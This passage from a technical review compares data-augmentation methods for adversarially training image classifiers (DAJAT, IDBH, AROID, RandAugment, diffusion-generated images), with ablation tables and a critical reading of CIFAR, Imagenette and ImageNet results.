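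The short attack limits the training time added by the extra copies. With three copies and two steps each, DAJAT takes 219 seconds per epoch on a ResNet-18, compared with 228 for the ten-step version of TRADES with AWP. But training with short attacks can cause gradient masking, in which the network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. The rising bound is meant to prevent this. When Addepalli and colleagues used a fixed bound of 8/255 on a WRN-34-10, robust accuracy collapsed after epoch 87 and ended at 31.01%, while clean accuracy rose to 91.46%. With the rising bound, the same network reached 56.98% robust accuracy. The fixed bound did not cause this collapse on the ResNet-18.

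### What separate normalisation does

Addepalli and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation layers need a separate measured mean and variance for each of the two kinds of copy, or a separate learned scale and shift. They trained a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with GAMA, the attack they use for most of their ablations.

| Separate for base and AutoAugment copies | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
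|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, scale and shift | 88.90 | 57.22 |
| Mean and variance only | 88.61 | 56.91 |
| Scale and shift only | 88.86 | 57.01 |
| Nothing | 89.08 | 53.86 |

Separating either the learned scales and shifts or the means and variances recovers nearly all of the benefit, even though the means and variances were much more alike. The scales and shifts differed most in the early layers, which respond to colours and edges. This fits the idea that the two kinds of copy differ mainly in low-level features. When the researchers tested the first network in the table with the layers trained on AutoAugment copies, keeping every other weight the same, its clean accuracy fell to 76.17% and its robust accuracy to 44.45%.

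When Addepalli and colleagues shared the normalisation layers in a ResNet-18 trained with three AutoAugment copies, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 43.57%, while clean accuracy did not change. When they also removed the divergence term, robust accuracy fell to 4.20%. They take this as evidence that a network has difficulty converging if it uses the same normalisation layers for such different images.

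Sharing the layers cannot be the only cause, because the ResNet-18 still reached 50.01% with shared layers in their earlier experiment, where half of each batch received the base augmentation and half received AutoAugment. The drop to 43.57% must also depend on something else in DAJAT's set-up, such as the several copies of each image or the way the program passes them through the network. A robust accuracy of 4.20% alongside a clean accuracy of 75.64% suggests that the two-step attack failed during training. Repeating the ablation with a ten-step attack would show whether it did.

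The WRN-34-10 results give a more believable estimate. Robust accuracy was 55.58% with the base augmentation alone, 54.15% with half-and-half batches, 53.86% with DAJAT and shared normalisation layers, and 57.22% with DAJAT and separate normalisation layers. Separate normalisation therefore turned a loss of 1 to 2 points into a gain of about the same size.

*DAT* (2024) reports similar effects when training on images recombined in the frequency domain. It gives the original and recombined images separate normalisation layers. The means and variances were similar for the two kinds of image, but the learned scales and shifts differed a lot, and performance with a single set of layers was quite different. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) uses one set of layers for clean images and another for attacked ones, whereas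 DAJAT puts an image and its attacked version through the same layers. Both designs keep a single set for testing, so the network can be used without identifying the type of image.

### Results

The table lists clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, after 110 epochs. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, here at 128 by 128 pixels. The ten-step baseline is TRADES with AWP and weight averaging, and the two-step baseline is DAJAT's training method with only a base copy.

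| Dataset and network | Ten-step baseline | Two-step baseline | DAJAT, two AutoAugment copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.41 / 49.67 | 82.41 / 49.80 | 85.99 / 51.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.10 / 55.87 | 86.71 / 55.36 | 88.90 / 56.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.88 / 25.52 | 62.05 / 26.10 | 66.84 / 27.32 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.73 / 29.59 | 65.75 / 30.23 | 68.74 / 31.30 |
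| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 82.03 / 56.89 | 82.34 / 56.96 | 86.01 / 62.31 |

The two-step baseline is the better comparison for judging the effect of the extra copies because it uses the same rising bound and other training details. On the CIFAR datasets, DAJAT improves on this baseline by 1.1 to 1.7 points under AutoAttack and by 2.2 to 4.8 points on clean images. On Imagenette, the robust gain is instead larger than the clean gain, at 5.4 points.

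A single AutoAugment copy provides most of the robustness gain. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.06% with one copy, 51.48% with two and 51.56% with three. On Imagenette and on CIFAR-100 with the larger network, adding the third copy slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack.

Addepalli and colleagues also trained for 200 epochs, gradually raising the number of attack steps from two to five, and tested on corrupted images. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

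| Dataset and network | Ten-step baseline, 200 epochs | DAJAT, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 72.64 | 76.13 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-34-10 | 75.83 | 80.12 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | 47.95 | 54.85 |
| CIFAR-100-C, WRN-34-10 | 48.95 | 56.95 |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 3.7 and 3.4 points for the same two networks, while accuracy on corrupted images rose by 3.5 and 4.3 points. Much of the improvement on corrupted images may therefore come from better classification in general. Someone who cares only about corruptions also has little reason to train adversarially, since Yin and colleagues reached 86.1% on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary training and part of AutoAugment's policy, though on a slightly different network.

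DAJAT can also lower robustness to large perturbations, a drawback that the main results don't show. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 instead of 8/255, adding DAJAT to TRADES with AWP lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.23% to 16.33% on the ResNet-18 and from 23.27% to 19.73% on the WRN-34-10. Accuracy on clean and mildly attacked images rose, but robustness to strong attacks fell. The effect depends on the base method. Adding DAJAT to OAAT, which was designed for larger perturbations, raised accuracy at both bounds, and on the ResNet-18 the combination reached 52.21% at 8/255 and 22.78% at 16/255.

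### Is it the diversity?

Addepalli and colleagues' experiments only partly support their claim that the gain comes from diversity, at least for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

DAJAT's robustness gain may come from more thorough training rather than from diverse augmentations. When the ten-step baseline was trained for 200 epochs instead of 110, the ResNet-18 reached 51.45% under AutoAttack with only the base augmentation, about the same as DAJAT's 51.48%. DAJAT's clean accuracy was still 4 points higher, at 85.99% against 81.99%. Based on the reported times per epoch, DAJAT trained in 6.7 hours on two GPUs and the longer baseline in 12.7, but faster training is not the benefit that the diversity argument predicts.

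The two-step baseline gained less from longer training, reaching 83.05% clean accuracy and 50.31% robust accuracy under the GAMA attack after 220 epochs. DAJAT with one AutoAugment copy reached 85.60% and 51.27% in half as many epochs. Both runs processed the same number of image copies, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference.

A more direct test is to replace the AutoAugment copy with a second base copy, which keeps the extra computation and the divergence term but removes the drastic changes. The paper reports conflicting results for this test. In its comparison of augmentations, robust accuracy was 51.30% with a second base copy and 51.23% with an AutoAugment copy, so AutoAugment added nothing. In its main ablation, the corresponding figures were 49.88% and 51.27%. The paper doesn't explain why the two results for a second base copy differ, and chance is an unlikely reason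 because three runs of DAJAT stayed within 0.14 points of each other. AutoAugment's contribution to robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 1.4 points, depending on which figure is right. With two extra copies, the only comparison favors AutoAugment, 51.71% to 51.09%.

The clean accuracies are more consistent. AutoAugment beat the second base copy by 1.3 points in one experiment and 1.7 in the other, and the lead grew to 2.4 with two extra copies.

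If robust accuracy depended on diversity, a more varied policy should also beat a less varied one. Addepalli and colleagues replaced AutoAugment with ten other augmentations, several of them far less varied. The table shows robust accuracy under GAMA when each augmentation is the only one added to the base augmentation, and when DAJAT uses it for one extra copy.

| Augmentation | Alone (%) | In DAJAT (%) | Clean accuracy in DAJAT (%) |
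|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 48.11 | 51.23 | 84.94 |
| AutoAugment without geometric operations | 48.80 | 51.40 | 84.94 |
| Color only | 49.87 | 51.48 | 84.39 |
| Sharpness only | 49.85 | 50.54 | 84.30 |
| Brightness only | 46.42 | 50.94 | 84.56 |
| Contrast only | 46.54 | 50.77 | 84.21 |
| Cutout | 50.14 | 51.40 | 84.91 |
| RandAugment | 44.66 | 51.01 | 84.61 |
| AugMix | 48.84 | 50.40 | 84.96 |
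| CutMix | 41.57 | 50.90 | 82.33 |
| MixUp | 45.07 | 50.18 | 85.18 |

Color alone did slightly better than the full policy, which combines it with eleven other operations. Cutout, which leaves most of the image unchanged, did as well as AutoAugment with its geometric operations removed. So using many different operations does little for robust accuracy here.

Used alone, these augmentations gave robust accuracies from 41.57% to 50.14%. With DAJAT, they gave 50.18% to 51.48%, all above the base augmentation's 50.00%. DAJAT prevents the loss of robustness that some of them cause alone, so people training a model no longer have to choose one carefully. But the small differences that remain suggest that DAJAT doesn't gain much robustness from any particular augmentation.

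CutMix improved further when Addepalli and colleagues switched to code better suited to it. Using that code with a modified ResNet-18 and 200 epochs, they reached 49.24% with CutMix alone and 52.22% with DAJAT using two CutMix copies. AutoAugment may therefore not be the best choice for DAJAT's extra copies, even though the method was built around it.

Better clean accuracy at equal robustness is still an improvement, because TRADES has a weight that trades one for the other. However, when the researchers raised that weight, clean accuracy kept falling while robust accuracy levelled off, so a trainer couldn't turn all of the extra clean accuracy into robustness.

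To address the objection about longer training, Addepalli and colleagues also trained DAJAT for 200 epochs, the same as the longer baseline, and with more attack steps. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 reached 52.50%, a point above that baseline, and the WRN-34-10 reached 57.81%, compared with 56.17% for its baseline. On CIFAR-100, DAJAT led by 1.7 points with the ResNet-18 and 3.2 points with the WRN-34-10. However, longer training had lowered the WRN-34-10 baseline from 29.59% to 28.68%, and DAJAT's lead over the higher figure is 2.3 points.

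The gain also grows with network size, as their explanation implies. On CIFAR-100, after 110 epochs of training, DAJAT raised the accuracy of a WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack by 1.7 points and that of the deeper WRN-34-20 by 2.7 points, to 32.55%.

The paper's strongest result is a 5.4-point gain on Imagenette, a small dataset, where augmentation would be expected to help. When the researchers trained on class-balanced fractions of CIFAR-10, augmentation again mainly improved clean accuracy, which rose by 5 to 9 points, while robust accuracy rose by an average of 1.3. Tack and colleagues found a larger robust advantage with scarce data. Using a tenth of CIFAR-10, their method reached 41.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 34.7% for AWP.

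These replies make it unlikely that DAJAT's advantage comes only from training time. They don't establish whether AutoAugment's diversity produces it, because Addepalli and colleagues tested the second base copy only on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18. The same control on Imagenette or with a WRN-34-20 would be far more informative, since the gains there are large enough to measure how much diversity contributes.

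### Later methods

Later work has taken up the two designs more readily than the AutoAugment copies. *DAT* has the separate normalisation layers, but for its recombined images. Wang, Ye and colleagues start from the penalty on attacked copies and use only crops and flips. Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), blends the two attacked copies of an image in a random ratio. The network's prediction for the blend then has to match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. With attacked copies $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$ of the augmented images $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, the penalty is the divergence between

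$$f\big(\beta\dot x' + (1-\beta)\ddot x'\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \beta f(\dot x) + (1-\beta) f(\ddot x)$$

RAAT also reduces the attack to a tenth of its usual strength on images that the model misclassifies even under the weaker attack. A ResNet-18 trained with RAAT reached 83.69% accuracy on clean images and 47.94% under AutoAttack, barely above the 83.42% and 47.72% reached with the older penalty in the same experiments.

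Wang and colleagues then added RAAT to a stronger training method with weight averaging. Their PreAct-ResNet-18 reached 82.76% and 51.65%, the best balance among the 12 methods they compared. They did not include DAJAT, which had scored higher on both measures four years earlier, with 85.71% and 52.50% on a ResNet-18 also trained for 200 epochs. The networks and training details differ slightly, but both studies used AutoAttack with the same bound.

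DAJAT's extra layers may not always be necessary. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* tested DAJAT on data with very unequal class sizes. DAJAT made TRADES more robust, but only about as much as RandAugment did, and RandAugment doesn't need a second set of normalisation layers, a divergence term or extra copies. On the balanced CIFAR-10 data used by Addepalli and colleagues, however, adding RandAugment directly had lowered robust accuracy by more than 5 points. The benefit of DAJAT's additions therefore depends heavily on the dataset and the rest of the training method.

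## Policies chosen for robust accuracy, and generated images

AutoAugment's search scored policies only by clean accuracy, which may explain its mixed results in adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues raised this possibility when they reused the published policy. Repeating the search with robust accuracy as the reward would test it. But adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, so a CIFAR-10 search that took 5,000 GPU hours would take more than 50,000. Li and Spratling wrote that such a search was not feasible for them. Researchers have looked for ways to fit a policy to adversarial training that need less computation.

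### Leaving out harmful operations

Rebuffi and colleagues first tuned RandAugment's two settings on a WRN-28-10. The best of 12 combinations reached a robust accuracy of 55.46%, about the same as AutoAugment's policy without tuning, so adjusting the overall strength for robust accuracy was not enough.

They then removed Invert, Posterize and Solarize, which they had found harmful when testing single operations, and tried the 12 combinations again. The best result rose to 56.51%, still below the 57.50% of CutMix alone. Combining the reduced RandAugment with CutMix gave 58.09%, the highest figure in these experiments.

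Removing the same three operations would probably help AutoAugment less. They made up a fifth of RandAugment's operations, but AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy applies one of them to only about 10% of images, and usually that one is Solarize, the least consistently harmful of the three. Invert, the most harmful, was not in the original RandAugment. The library version that Rebuffi and colleagues used had added it, so part of their improvement came from undoing that addition.

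### Hardness and diversity set by hand

Before designing their own policy, Li and Spratling tested AutoAugment by repeating the experiment in which Tack and colleagues had found a gain of 10 points, with the same training settings. Accuracy under PGD again rose above the baseline's late in training, but under AutoAttack the gain over an early-stopped baseline almost disappeared. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent, at the checkpoint most robust to PGD. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and IDBH is Li and Spratling's own method.

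| Augmentation | WRN-34-1, clean | WRN-34-1, robust | PreAct-ResNet-18, clean | PreAct-ResNet-18, robust | The same, with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base augmentation | 78.37 | 45.11 | 82.50 | 48.21 | 49.18 |
| With Cutout | 77.65 | 45.22 | 83.35 | 49.18 | 50.18 |
| With AutoAugment and Cutout | 74.59 | 42.62 | 83.41 | 49.15 | 49.53 |
| With TrivialAugment and Cutout | 73.19 | 42.06 | 81.68 | 48.83 | 49.25 |
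| IDBH | 79.07 | 46.15 | 83.96 | 50.74 | 51.49 |

These results also suggest that network size explains why earlier studies disagreed about AutoAugment better than weight averaging does. AutoAugment lowered the robust accuracy of the narrow WRN-34-1 by 2.5 points and slightly raised that of the larger ResNet. Weight averaging, which had seemed a likely explanation, reduced AutoAugment's lead on the ResNet from 0.9 points to 0.4. Li and Spratling suspect that the studies used networks of different capacity and that some left out the Cutout step of the original recipe.

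IDBH stands for "Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness". Li and Spratling had found that diversity generally helps adversarial training, while hardness helps only up to a limit that depends on the network. They therefore built a varied policy whose strength they could tune. It changes each image in four steps:

1. It flips the image half the time. (For house numbers, it never does.)
2. It usually applies Cropshift, which cuts a random number of rows and columns from the edges and puts the remaining picture at a random place in a black frame.
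3. It applies one operation that changes colour or shape, at a random strength.
4. Depending on the version, it may erase a random rectangle.

Cropshift replaces the usual padding and cropping, which can produce only 81 different crops. Cropshift can produce hundreds of versions just by removing four rows and four columns, because it varies both which ones it removes and where it places the rest of the image. The number of rows and columns removed also sets the hardness fairly precisely, whereas ordinary cropping may remove four rows and four columns from one image and nothing from the next.

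The operations available in the third step include none that Rebuffi and colleagues found harmful. Li and Spratling also limited Brightness and Contrast to factors of at least 0.5, where AutoAugment goes down to 0.1, because they considered the lowest settings extremely hard. In their measurements, halving the contrast of the test images cut a WRN-34-1's robust accuracy from 47% to about 15%, while removing nearly all the colour cut it only to about 35%. These results support their view, and also the earlier suggestion that Brightness and Contrast were so harmful in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments because they can make images very faint.

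Li and Spratling defined 80 candidate policies and searched for the one with the highest robust accuracy, adversarially training a network for each one they tried. For the ResNet, the search took about 413 hours on an A100 GPU, or roughly five hours per candidate. The best policy for WRN-34-1 removes at most five lines and erases nothing, while the best for the ResNet removes up to ten lines and erases up to a third of the image. For SVHN, the search selected shears and rotations over colour changes, as AutoAugment's search had, but it had only two versions of this step to choose from.

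IDBH beat AutoAugment's robust accuracy by 1.6 points on the ResNet and 3.5 on WRN-34-1. But Li and Spratling tuned IDBH for each network and used AutoAugment as published. They also tuned the size of Cutout's grey square, and on the ResNet, Cutout then did as well as AutoAugment. Much of IDBH's advantage may therefore come from matching the strength of its augmentation to the network. Cropshift contributed about 0.6 points, judging by a separately tuned version of IDBH with ordinary cropping.

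IDBH also combines well with other defences. With adversarial weight perturbation and weight averaging, it reached 58.16% accuracy under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-10, close to DAJAT's 57.81%, even though Li and Spratling had not tuned it for that network. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) paired IDBH with a simplified training recipe. Accuracy under the stronger of the paper's two attacks rose from 50.66% to 51.54%, and to 52.30% with weight averaging. It also no longer fell towards the end of training.

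### AROID learns a policy for each image

Li, Spratling and Jianing Qiu then automated the choice in *AROID*, which they call the first automated augmentation method made specifically for adversarial robustness. A second network, the policy model, takes each training image as input and outputs probabilities for the same four kinds of change that IDBH uses. The program samples one setting of each kind, changes the image and attacks the result, and the classifier trains on the attacked image as usual. The policy can differ between images, and it can change over time because the policy model trains alongside the classifier.

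The policy model's main objective has two parts. For an image $x$ and its augmented version $\hat x$, it tries to maximise

$$\big[L(\hat x + \delta;\theta) - L(\hat x;\theta)\big] - \lambda\big[L(\hat x;\theta_0) - L(x;\theta_0)\big]$$

The first bracket, called vulnerability, is the amount by which an attack $\delta$ raises the loss of the classifier being trained, $\theta$. The second is the extra loss that the augmentation causes in a fixed classifier, $\theta_0$, trained on unaugmented images without attacks. It measures how far the augmentation has moved the image from the original data. The paper calls this affinity, although here a larger value means a less familiar image. Suppose one augmentation has a vulnerability of 1.2 and raises the fixed classifier's loss by 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.4$, it scores 1.0. A more drastic one with a vulnerability of 1.4 and an extra loss of 1.5 scores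 only 0.8, so the policy model learns to choose the milder one more often.

A third objective penalises probabilities that become very small or very large, which keeps the policy varied. Without it, the policy model converged on a few changes, and robust accuracy fell from 50.57% to 22.47%. Removing the vulnerability term lowered robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and removing the affinity term lowered it by 1.2.

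AROID replaces AutoAugment's reward with a guess about which training images will be useful. This reward doesn't measure robust accuracy on held-out images, so AROID doesn't have to train a classifier to the end for every policy it considers. Every few batches, it samples several augmentations of the same images, scores them and uses REINFORCE to make the better ones more likely. REINFORCE is a simpler relative of the method that trained AutoAugment's controller.

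| Method | Hours for the CIFAR-10 search | GPU | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 5,000 | P100 | 83.27 | 49.20 |
| IDBH | 413 | A100 | 84.23 | 50.47 |
| AROID | 9.5 | A100 | 84.68 | 50.57 |
| AROID, fewer policy updates and samples | 6.2 | A100 | 83.63 | 50.52 |

The accuracies are for a PreAct-ResNet-18. An A100 is a much faster GPU than a P100, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much computation AutoAugment needed. Someone who copies AutoAugment's published policy also doesn't have to run the search, while AROID usually needs a new value of $\lambda$ for each network and dataset, and each value tried requires another training run. A finished AROID policy model can be reused, though. One trained with a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 gave 29.67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 29.75% for one trained on CIFAR-100 itself.

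On larger networks and harder data, the comparison looks like this, with clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | Base augmentation | AutoAugment | IDBH | AROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.83 / 52.26 | 87.71 / 54.60 | 88.61 / 55.29 | 88.99 / 55.91 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 61.44 / 27.98 | 64.10 / 29.08 | 60.93 / 29.03 | 64.44 / 29.75 |
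| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 55.04 / 24.83 | 58.51 / 25.28 | 59.38 / 26.24 | 60.17 / 26.56 |

AutoAugment, again with Cutout, improved both accuracies in every row. On CIFAR-10 it gained 2.3 points of robust accuracy with the WRN-34-10, which continues the pattern of larger networks benefiting more. The size of this gain is uncertain because Li and Spratling earlier measured 53.42% for the same network with the base augmentation. AROID outperformed AutoAugment by 0.7 to 1.3 points.

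AutoAugment's effect also depends on the training loss. When the team trained the PreAct-ResNet-18 with TRADES, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy from 49.10% to 48.64%, while AROID raised it to 51.33%. With Mądry's method, AutoAugment had raised robust accuracy on the same network by about a point. Tack and colleagues had blamed TRADES for AutoAugment's poor results elsewhere, and these results seem to support that explanation for a small network.

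On CIFAR-10, the choice of operations apparently depends little on whether a policy is optimized for clean or robust accuracy. AROID's policy model learned to choose colour changes such as Equalize and Sharpness often, and Rotate, Solarize and Posterize rarely. AutoAugment's policy is similar, apart from a few uses of Solarize. The two differ more in timing. AutoAugment's policy is fixed, while AROID's changes during training. AROID hardly ever erased large parts of an image in the first 100 epochs, then did so more often after the first cut in the learning rate, which is when robust overfitting usually sets in.

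Learning the policy also helped more than it does in ordinary training, where TrivialAugment's random choices match AutoAugment. On the PreAct-ResNet-18, sampling uniformly from AROID's own set of augmentations gave 49.18% robust accuracy, about the same as AutoAugment, and only 81.00% clean accuracy. The learned policy was 1.4 points better on robust accuracy and 3.7 points better on clean accuracy.

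### Operations that help only in a mixture

Removing Solarize helped Rebuffi and colleagues, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* reports a benefit from adding it. The largest class in that paper's data has 50 times as many images as the smallest, and the researchers used a loss that corrects for the imbalance. A ResNet-18 trained with this loss alone reached 31.78% accuracy under AutoAttack. The researchers then removed the three operations that had clearly lowered robustness on their own (Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize) from RandAugment's 14 and added them back step by step.

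| RandAugment's menu | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 operations | 67.80 | 32.12 |
| With one of the three added | 67.60 to 68.57 | 32.51 to 32.76 |
| With two added | 68.36 to 68.53 | 33.02 to 33.49 |
| With all three added | 70.86 | 34.24 |

They attribute the improvement to diversity, and in a separate experiment with randomly chosen sets of operations, robust accuracy also rose with the number of operations. The failure of single operations is weaker evidence for this explanation. Equalize and AutoContrast have no strength setting, so a RandAugment with only one of them changes every image in the same way each time. With Equalize, the network trains on equalised photographs but has to classify ordinary ones. The failure therefore reflects a mismatch between training and test images as much as a lack of variety, and the mismatch largely disappears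 when 13 other operations are also used. The table doesn't have this problem, because each operation's share of the augmentations changes only slightly between 11 and 14 operations.

Rebuffi and colleagues' set of operations included Invert, which did far more damage than Solarize, and they removed three operations at once. Solarize may therefore have been harmless in their mixture too, so this result contradicts theirs less directly than it seems to.

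On these data, AutoAugment raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy to 33.69%, slightly less than RandAugment did, and a WRN-34-10's from 32.80% to 37.15%. Clean accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on both. The WRN-34-10's gain of more than 4 points in robust accuracy is AutoAugment's largest over an early-stopped baseline in any of these studies. Some classes here have very few images, and augmentation generally helps more when data are scarce. RandAugment's advantage on the ResNet-18 was also larger at class-imbalance ratios of 50 and 100 (2.0 to 2.5 points) than at ratios of 10 and 20 (1.0 to 1.4 points).

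The same pattern appears in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each point. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) trained classifiers on these images. No single operation clearly improved robustness (Rotate gave a marginal gain), but robustness rose steadily as the researchers added more operations to RandAugment. *The Power of Many* (2025) likewise found that individual augmentation methods generally add little adversarial robustness, and it proposes combining several.

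### Generating new images instead

Every augmentation discussed so far alters existing images. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, can produce new ones. In the nearest-neighbour test from the preprint by Rebuffi's team, a training image was the closest match for 84% of CutMix images but only 22% of images from a diffusion model. Generated images therefore add more content that is missing from the training set. This alone wouldn't make them useful, since images with no recognisable content would also be unlike the training images.

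Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured how useful generated images are. They used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so the experiment used no outside data. For most tests, they generated five million images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier scored highest. About 70% of each batch was generated images and the rest was originals. An epoch still contained 50,000 images, so training took no longer. The table shows the accuracy of a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack after 400 epochs of TRADES with weight averaging.

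| Generated images | Best checkpoint (%) | Final weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

With half a million generated images, robust overfitting disappeared and the best checkpoint improved by more than 8 points. AutoAugment's gain was 1.2 points in the most similar experiment, by Rebuffi and colleagues.

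Better generated images raised robust accuracy more, but even poor ones helped. When the diffusion model took only 5 steps per image instead of 20, the distance from the real images, measured as FID, rose from 1.8 to 35.5. Robust accuracy was still 57.78%, compared with 54.37% without generated images. Addepalli and colleagues had measured an FID of 37.6 for AutoAugment's images. The two FIDs come from different image sets and aren't strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that distance from the real data is what limits AutoAugment.

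Wang and colleagues also tested whether AutoAugment adds anything once a network has a million generated images to learn from. It doesn't.

| Augmentation, with 1 million generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base augmentation | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| Cutout | 91.25 | 63.30 |
| IDBH | 91.08 | 63.24 |
| RandAugment | 91.14 | 63.12 |
| AutoAugment | 91.23 | 62.86 |
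| CutMix | 91.08 | 62.81 |

Robust accuracy with the base augmentation had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points over five runs, so AutoAugment's loss of half a point is probably real. Cutout and IDBH made no measurable difference. IDBH still does better than AutoAugment, as it did without generated images, but the gap has shrunk to 0.4 points.

This test used only one network, and a larger one might still benefit. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 real images from outside CIFAR-10, CutMix lowered a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by a point but raised that of a WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, from 65.88% to 66.56%.

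AROID's results with extra data are less clear. With 50 million generated images, it only raised a WRN-34-10's robust accuracy from 63.39% to 63.56%. *AROID* explains that the method works by reducing robust overfitting, and that with this much data there is hardly any overfitting left to reduce. But with 500,000 extra real images, AROID gained 3.5 to 3.9 points, even though Rebuffi and colleagues had found that the same kind of data already eliminates robust overfitting. Either augmentation also helps in some other way, or the baseline in that comparison was weak. A weak baseline is plausible, since its robust accuracy of 57.95% is below the 59.53% that other researchers had reported for similar training.

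Wang and colleagues' most robust model, a WRN-70-16, used only the base augmentation. It was trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images and reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% under AutoAttack. In 2023 the AutoAttack result was the highest on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and the first above 70% without outside data. The previous best without such data was 66.11%, also with generated images. The record had been rising by several points every year or two, so later models have probably passed 70.69%.

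### Vision transformers and ImageNet

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks on images of 32 by 32 pixels. *AROID* also includes tests on two vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. The paper also tests ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network trained on the full ImageNet. The results again list clean accuracy first, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

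| Dataset and network | Base augmentation | AutoAugment | CutMix | AROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/4 | 83.04 / 46.72 | 81.96 / 47.47 | 80.83 / 47.24 | 87.34 / 51.25 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 92.73 / 66.47 | 95.13 / 67.60 | 93.87 / 70.20 | 94.88 / 71.32 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 71.22 / 36.22 | 70.42 / 37.80 | – | 71.62 / 40.40 |

AutoAugment improved robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 points in all three cases but lowered clean accuracy in two of them. AROID improved robust accuracy by 4.2 to 4.9 points, more than it did for any of the convolutional networks trained on the CIFAR datasets. A policy fitted to adversarial training had its clearest advantage over AutoAugment in these cases, although the ImageNet figures come from single runs with a smaller perturbation bound of 4/255.

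Stronger augmentation may do even better on ImageNet. *AROID* reports that Singh, Croce and Hein found in 2023 that adversarial training on ImageNet works best with a heavy mixture of RandAugment, CutMix, MixUp and random erasing, and that their results were better than AROID's. The augmentations AROID could choose from in its ImageNet test did not include CutMix or MixUp. Adding CutMix to the options for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 55.56% to 56.44%, but with weight averaging there was no gain at the best checkpoint.

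Generated images may also be a less complete substitute on ImageNet. *AROID* cites a 2023 study of ordinary classifiers in which adding more than about 1.2 million generated ImageNet images lowered accuracy at resolutions of 256 pixels and above. In that study, adding more images kept improving accuracy at 64 pixels.
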